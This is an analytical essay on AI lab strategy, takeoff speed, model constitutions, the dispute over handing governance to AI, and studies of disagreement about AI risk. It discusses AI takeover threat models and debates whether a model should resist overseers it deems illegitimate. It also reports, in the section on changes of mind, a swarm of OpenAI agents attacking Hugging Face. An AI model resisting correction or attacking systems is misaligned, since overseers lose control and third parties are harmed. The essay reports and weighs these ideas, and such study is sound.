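Speed is harder to offset. METR's review of Anthropic took about twelve weeks from start to publication. If AI were improving at ten times its late-2026 speed, the report would describe systems more than two years of progress out of date. Christiano expects that labs' risk assessment and governance would probably not detect problems in time. Even if they did, he thinks delay would be risky, because someone might steal the finished system or the methods for building it.

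Staff dissent also takes time. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes widespread concern among employees at Anthropic and OpenAI that their internal models are advancing too quickly to release safely or to improve further. Worried employees have to agree on what is wrong and persuade someone with the authority to stop. If that takes a month, a sixth of a six-month takeoff has passed.

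Outside evaluators could speed this up if they were already inside the lab, as METR's now are at Anthropic. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He argues that someone who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them. METR takes no payment from the labs, but its individual researchers still face that temptation.

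### Writing values into the AI

A lab might protect its values from executives, officials and its own later changes of mind by training its AI systems to hold those values. A model specification describes how an AI should behave, and Anthropic calls the one for Claude a constitution. Developers use the text to produce and grade training examples, then test how closely the model's behaviour matches it. If they publish it, outsiders can also check the model's behaviour against it. When AI systems train their successors, the same text can guide each generation.

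Forethought recommends rules that require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, insert secret loyalties, or get around security. An AI workforce that followed these rules could refuse to cooperate, as reluctant employees do now. Forethought also wants several independent groups to try to make the models break the rules, and auditors to check the training data and code as well as the models.

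In a fast takeoff, the rules would have to survive many generations of models. If each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping a given rule, the chance that the rule survives ten generations is only about 60%, unless someone notices and repairs the losses. Labs also have internal versions of their models with few safety restrictions, which employees can use. A published constitution doesn't help if an executive gives orders to one of those versions.

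Rules can also conflict, as when authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. A harder problem is whether a model should always accept correction. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A model that always accepts correction lets people repair its faults, but it also serves a corrupt executive who controls the training. A model that resists people it considers illegitimate can stop that executive, but nobody can correct it if its own judgement is bad. Neither design works unless training can instil the intended behaviour.

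It also matters who writes the text. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. Obsolete dismisses this as little more than market research, because the company decides what to do with the answers and never asks whether people want the technology at all. Amodei has said representative governments could have input, but that he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are so slow.

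### The dispute over handing power to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about "handoverism", the critics' name for the view that people should eventually let AI systems govern. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke against giving up control. Ball told Mills that the belief is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

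Amodei replied that handing governance to AI would be a terrible idea, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often favours. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Mills relied on unnamed sources to describe the mood inside Anthropic, and the company's loudest critics run competing labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements.

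Others openly defend handing control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how people could ever be sure of that, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. The lab that built such an AI would have more influence over the future than any lab before it, because its decisions about the AI's values might become permanent.

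Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks could be hard to maintain in a fast takeoff. A lab might let AI design its own successors, then run the lab's security, then advise executives faster than they could check the advice. Each step would be a task, but people could lose control without deciding to. Amodei wants limits on recursive self-improvement partly for this reason, and Anthropic has said it doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously.

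In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that monitoring, together with aligned AI that stays ahead of misaligned AI, can keep people in charge. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Apart from not building superintelligence, Mowshowitz knows of no way to avoid handing control to AI that wouldn't be at least as bad. A lab with a year's lead could cap its own progress for a while.

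### Is it dangerous to want one good leader?

Buterin objects to Plan C because it is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing. Both hold that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", so "we" must build it first. He applies a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing between asymmetric weapons such as reasoned argument, which work better for people who are right, and weapons such as violence, which work equally well for everyone. By this test, racing for a lead is like violence, because a careless lab can race as well as a careful one and give the same reasons. Buterin also suspects that in most conflicts both sides have good cause to think they are right, so a winner who trusts its own judgement could do great harm without meaning to.

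Alexander supports a global pause. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he thinks a pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that humanity's chances then depend heavily on careful labs being ready to carry out Plan C. Alexander therefore opposes SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the demand that worried companies and employees quit the race even if others continue. Buterin's comparison doesn't address this worry, because the other labs may race whatever the careful ones do.

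His objection is stronger against efforts to make a decisive lead possible. Secrecy, huge concentrations of chips and weak oversight help any lab that gets in front. The leading lab has changed often in recent years, so people who want a careful lab to win may end up helping a careless one.

A single leader avoids some risk. In the earlier five-lab example, the chance of a catastrophe was 41%, while one of those labs alone would have a 10% chance. But suppose a lone leader that avoids a catastrophe then abuses its power with probability *p*. Its chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds the five labs' 59% only if *p* is below about 34%. This calculation favors the five labs by assuming that competition between them does no other damage. Nobody can estimate *p* with confidence for a company that has never held such power.

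Altman and Brockman argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That view also suits their company, since many people consider its main rival the front-runner. Forethought proposes that labs share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties and make their security strong enough to withstand their own senior executives. Sharing with auditors and public bodies need not help rivals catch up, if the recipients can keep the systems secure. Executives also have a selfish reason to accept such limits early, since none of them yet knows which lab will pull far ahead.

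## How do beliefs about leads and takeoff shape views of lab culture?

Few people who argue about Anthropic's worth have seen how its staff behave under pressure. Their verdicts depend largely on what they expect about leads, takeoff and alignment. The table below summarizes eight positions. It shortens long arguments, and for several people it reduces a range of probabilities to a phrase.

| Who | Lead one lab can hold | Takeoff | Alignment | Worth of a safety-minded lab |
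|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Hardly matters | Could be very fast | Far beyond today's methods | Almost none, unless it refuses to build |
| Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project | Months | Probably fast, perhaps from 2027 | Hard, but time helps | High if it leads and slows down |
| Greenblatt | Three months would be optimistic | Fast once AI does all AI research | Hard, partly solvable | Might halve the risk if it leads |
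| Amodei | A few months among American labs | Speeding up since mid-2026 | Solvable with care and time | High, through example and law |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Months could be decisive between states | Fast, about a year | Solvable, but easy to get wrong in a rush | Low, because the state should take charge |
| Christiano (2026) | Thieves could take it | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year | No current method has better than even odds | Depends on security and a pause now |
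| Narayanan and Kapoor | Short, and gives little power | Decades | A matter of ordinary engineering and oversight | Modest |
| Advocates of binding rules | Views differ | Views differ | Views differ | Welcome, but no substitute for law |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect alignment to fail whoever trains a superintelligence, leaving it with aims nobody chose. They therefore think a lead is useful only if the lab uses it to hold off building superintelligence. They want an international agreement to stop the race, and they could still want it while believing that everyone at Anthropic is honest and careful.

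Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. He has withdrawn his argument that a gradual takeoff lengthens a lead, so his concern with the leading company now rests mostly on a fast takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. If he is right, a few people at the leading company could soon have only months to decide whether to slow down, and their habits would matter a great deal.

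Ryan Greenblatt treats a lead as lowering risk by degrees. He estimates that a three-month lead for Anthropic might halve the chance of an AI takeover. On that estimate, having a careful leader would matter a great deal but still leave a one in five chance of disaster. People could therefore use the same estimate to justify either working at the lab or campaigning to stop it.

Dario Amodei's case depends most on his belief that how labs build AI affects the risk of disaster. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Since no American lab has a long lead, he relies on the Race to the Top to change how other labs behave. He thinks leads matter far more between states, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China,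 *2028* (2026), estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected automated research to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". But he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence and expected the US government to take over, so his view of leads didn't necessarily make the leading lab's culture a major concern for him. He also wanted the American lead to be large enough that the project could give up part of it for safety. Two years later, the US government has a voluntary accord with six companies but no national project.

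Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, though he speaks only for himself. In his Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that labs can't protect their leads. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, after which a lab that saw its models going wrong could no longer slow down. He therefore calls for a pause now. He thinks a careful lab's value lies in what it does before takeoff, and that a lab that saves all its caution for the last few months may have no lead left to use.

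*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will take decades to change the economy because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. In their account, a lab with a better model gains customers but not power over anyone, and much of the safety work falls to the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI. A careful lab therefore resembles a careful carmaker. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with better safety records have generally done better. Their argument is weakest for cyberattacks, because attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt the technology.

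Advocates of binding rules don't need to agree about takeoff. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but still thinks the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests that Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they can prevent theft. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives even if no Democrat defected. How fast AI improves still matters, because a law that takes three years to pass is of little use in a takeoff that starts next year.

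### The same values, opposite advice

Amodei has promised to stop if he ever decides that AI cannot be built safely. If he means it, changing his mind on that one question would bring him to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it might be the best available if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

A numerical example shows how such beliefs affect practical advice. Suppose a group of researchers could raise a careful lab's chance of pulling a year ahead from 30% to 35%, and lower a careless lab's chance by the same amount. Their work would also speed up the race, adding one percentage point to the risk that people lose control. In the invented figures used earlier, a careful leader was 50 points more likely than a careless one to keep control if alignment was moderately hard, 15 points if it was probably easy and 8 points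 if it was probably very hard. Joining the careful lab would therefore lower the risk by 2.5, 0.75 or 0.4 points, before counting the extra point from the faster race.

They should therefore join only if they think alignment is moderately hard. Optimists and pessimists both advise against joining, for opposite reasons, while people between them favor it, even though all three groups want the same thing.

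The advice changes again for researchers who expect rivals to match the careful lab within weeks. They will give very little weight to its chance of a long lead, and may do more good by working on a law that covers all the labs. They could still join the lab because it might influence its rivals, as Amodei hopes.

People who disagree about the conditions can also agree on what to do. Kokotajlo's opponent in the debate, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and expects full automation around 2040. He and Kokotajlo both thought that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if that plan needs a global treaty. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. Anthropic and the two debaters disagree about how to bargain with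 a rival state, whatever they think about takeoff.

Some disputes concern legitimacy, and better forecasts of takeoff would not settle them. Karpf would object to a company setting its own rules even if its judgement were good. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, distrusts the government instead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. In the dispute over handing power to AI, Amodei said there should be no single decision-maker, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

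Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Amodei's answer would help to separate the two kinds of disagreement. If he said yes, his objection to pausing would be about rivals. If he said no, it would also be about the benefits of AI or his confidence that careful developers can build it safely.

### What studies of the disagreement have found

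In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to investigate where disputes about AI risk start. The models broke down arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast into 1,943 conclusions and their premises, with a median of five premises per conclusion. They labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic, including arguments by speakers who had never met, and looked for the premises on which the two speakers contradicted each other.

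| Topic | Optimistic / pessimistic conclusions | Pairs compared | Pairs whose conclusions contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 / 106 | 9,182 | 82% |
| Jobs | 66 / 36 | 2,358 | 37% |
| Human relationships | 36 / 29 | 1,030 | 26% |

Most of the disagreement about existential risk and jobs came from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values and definitions mattered much more in the debate about relationships, where speakers disagreed about whether an artificial companion counts as a real connection.

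Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of AI. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. One of LeCun's premises was that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to care which lab is ahead.

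The method may understate the role of values. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, so the models had to infer them by assuming each speaker was being coherent. Human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. Discussion on the podcast also tends to be scientific and technical, and people's stated reasons may differ from their actual ones.

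In an earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 forecasters and experts, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved far. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected one of the best of these to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

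The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When asked about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly AI would become dangerous. This makes it more likely that evidence can settle the argument, but the 2030 questions were expected to have only a small effect, which suggests the evidence may come late.

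### Changes of mind

Anthropic's public position changed considerably in about a year. In 2025 it supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and little more. Amodei says this was because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have targeted the wrong ones. Anthropic had learned this from its own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the compliance work.

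After Mythos showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws, Amodei asked for rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would check powerful models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. In September he called for slower progress, saying that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. By November he wanted regulators to be able to stop even the training of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports.

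He had changed his beliefs about speed and danger, but he wrote that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same". He still thinks the company lowers total risk by existing, and says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei's new demands follow from the change in speed, because influence by example takes time. Google DeepMind published its safety framework eight months after Anthropic published the first one. At twice the old pace of progress, eight months brings as much change as sixteen used to, and a delay that long would outlast a six-month takeoff. Law is slower still, and he says Congress can take several years to act. A belief in fast takeoff therefore supports passing a law before takeoff starts and weakens the case for relying on either law or example afterward.

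Christiano's views have moved as well. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". His view had recently shifted strongly because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's report that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled in the year after that, his 2018 prediction about takeoff would fail, because no four-year doubling would have come first.

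METR's report changed other minds too. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people have overreacted to the report, partly because they had underreacted to earlier evidence. METR studied one company, and its results have a wide margin of error, so the report is better evidence for faster AI progress in 2027 than for any particular event that year.

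### Do people believe what suits them?

A lab that wants to justify its existence has an incentive to believe that careful work can make AI safe and that its own place in the race matters. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position" on safety because it is the only way to justify the Race to the Top. Karpf says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would have the government require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. Le Pogam similarly argues that rules too costly to meet without armies of lawyers will keep newcomers out.

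The clearest evidence for the charge is an old investor presentation, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was raising money, so it had an obvious reason to say this. The prediction has not come true so far, as the leading American labs have since repeatedly overtaken one another within weeks or months.

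Anthropic's chief executive, however, now says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which weakens any claim that his company could settle the outcome by winning. He also doubts that AI can safely be "fully entrusted" to companies or governments. A sceptic could answer that a close race makes a six-week delay look more generous. But an interest that can explain both a claim and its opposite is poor evidence of why anyone made either one.

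Other companies have convenient beliefs too. OpenAI's case for competition suits OpenAI, and LeCun's belief that breakthroughs spread quickly suited Meta, which was then giving its models away. A lab's staff can also come to share a convenient belief without self-deception, because the people who join a careful lab are those who think one can do good. The lab will then hear fewer doubts from its own staff, whether or not the belief is true.

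The same suspicion applies to the critics. Someone who has refused to work at a lab, or urged others to refuse, would be uncomfortable learning that a careful lab had greatly reduced the risk. An organisation that campaigns to stop AI would lose much of its purpose if alignment proved manageable, and an academic who has spent years criticising technology executives may be slow to give one credit. Le Pogam runs an AI company, so his warning about rules also concerns his own business. None of this makes the critics wrong, and nobody has measured whether their beliefs are more or less biased than the labs'.

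A view deserves more trust when its holder stands to lose something by it. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and wants the labs to pause. Kokotajlo risked losing his shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei's call for slower progress is harder to judge. It meant a delay for his company, but a slowdown imposed on everyone would also help a company near the front stay there.

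Predictions would be a better test, but the available ones are too close together to discredit either side. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029 at 50%, and Erdil puts it at 20%. An observer who starts out giving their views equal weight should give Erdil's about 62% if no explosion has happened by then, and Kokotajlo's about 71% if one has. On these figures, even a quiet 2027 and 2028 would be only mild evidence against the warnings, though Mowshowitz expects some people to treat a quiet 2027 as proof that they were worthless.
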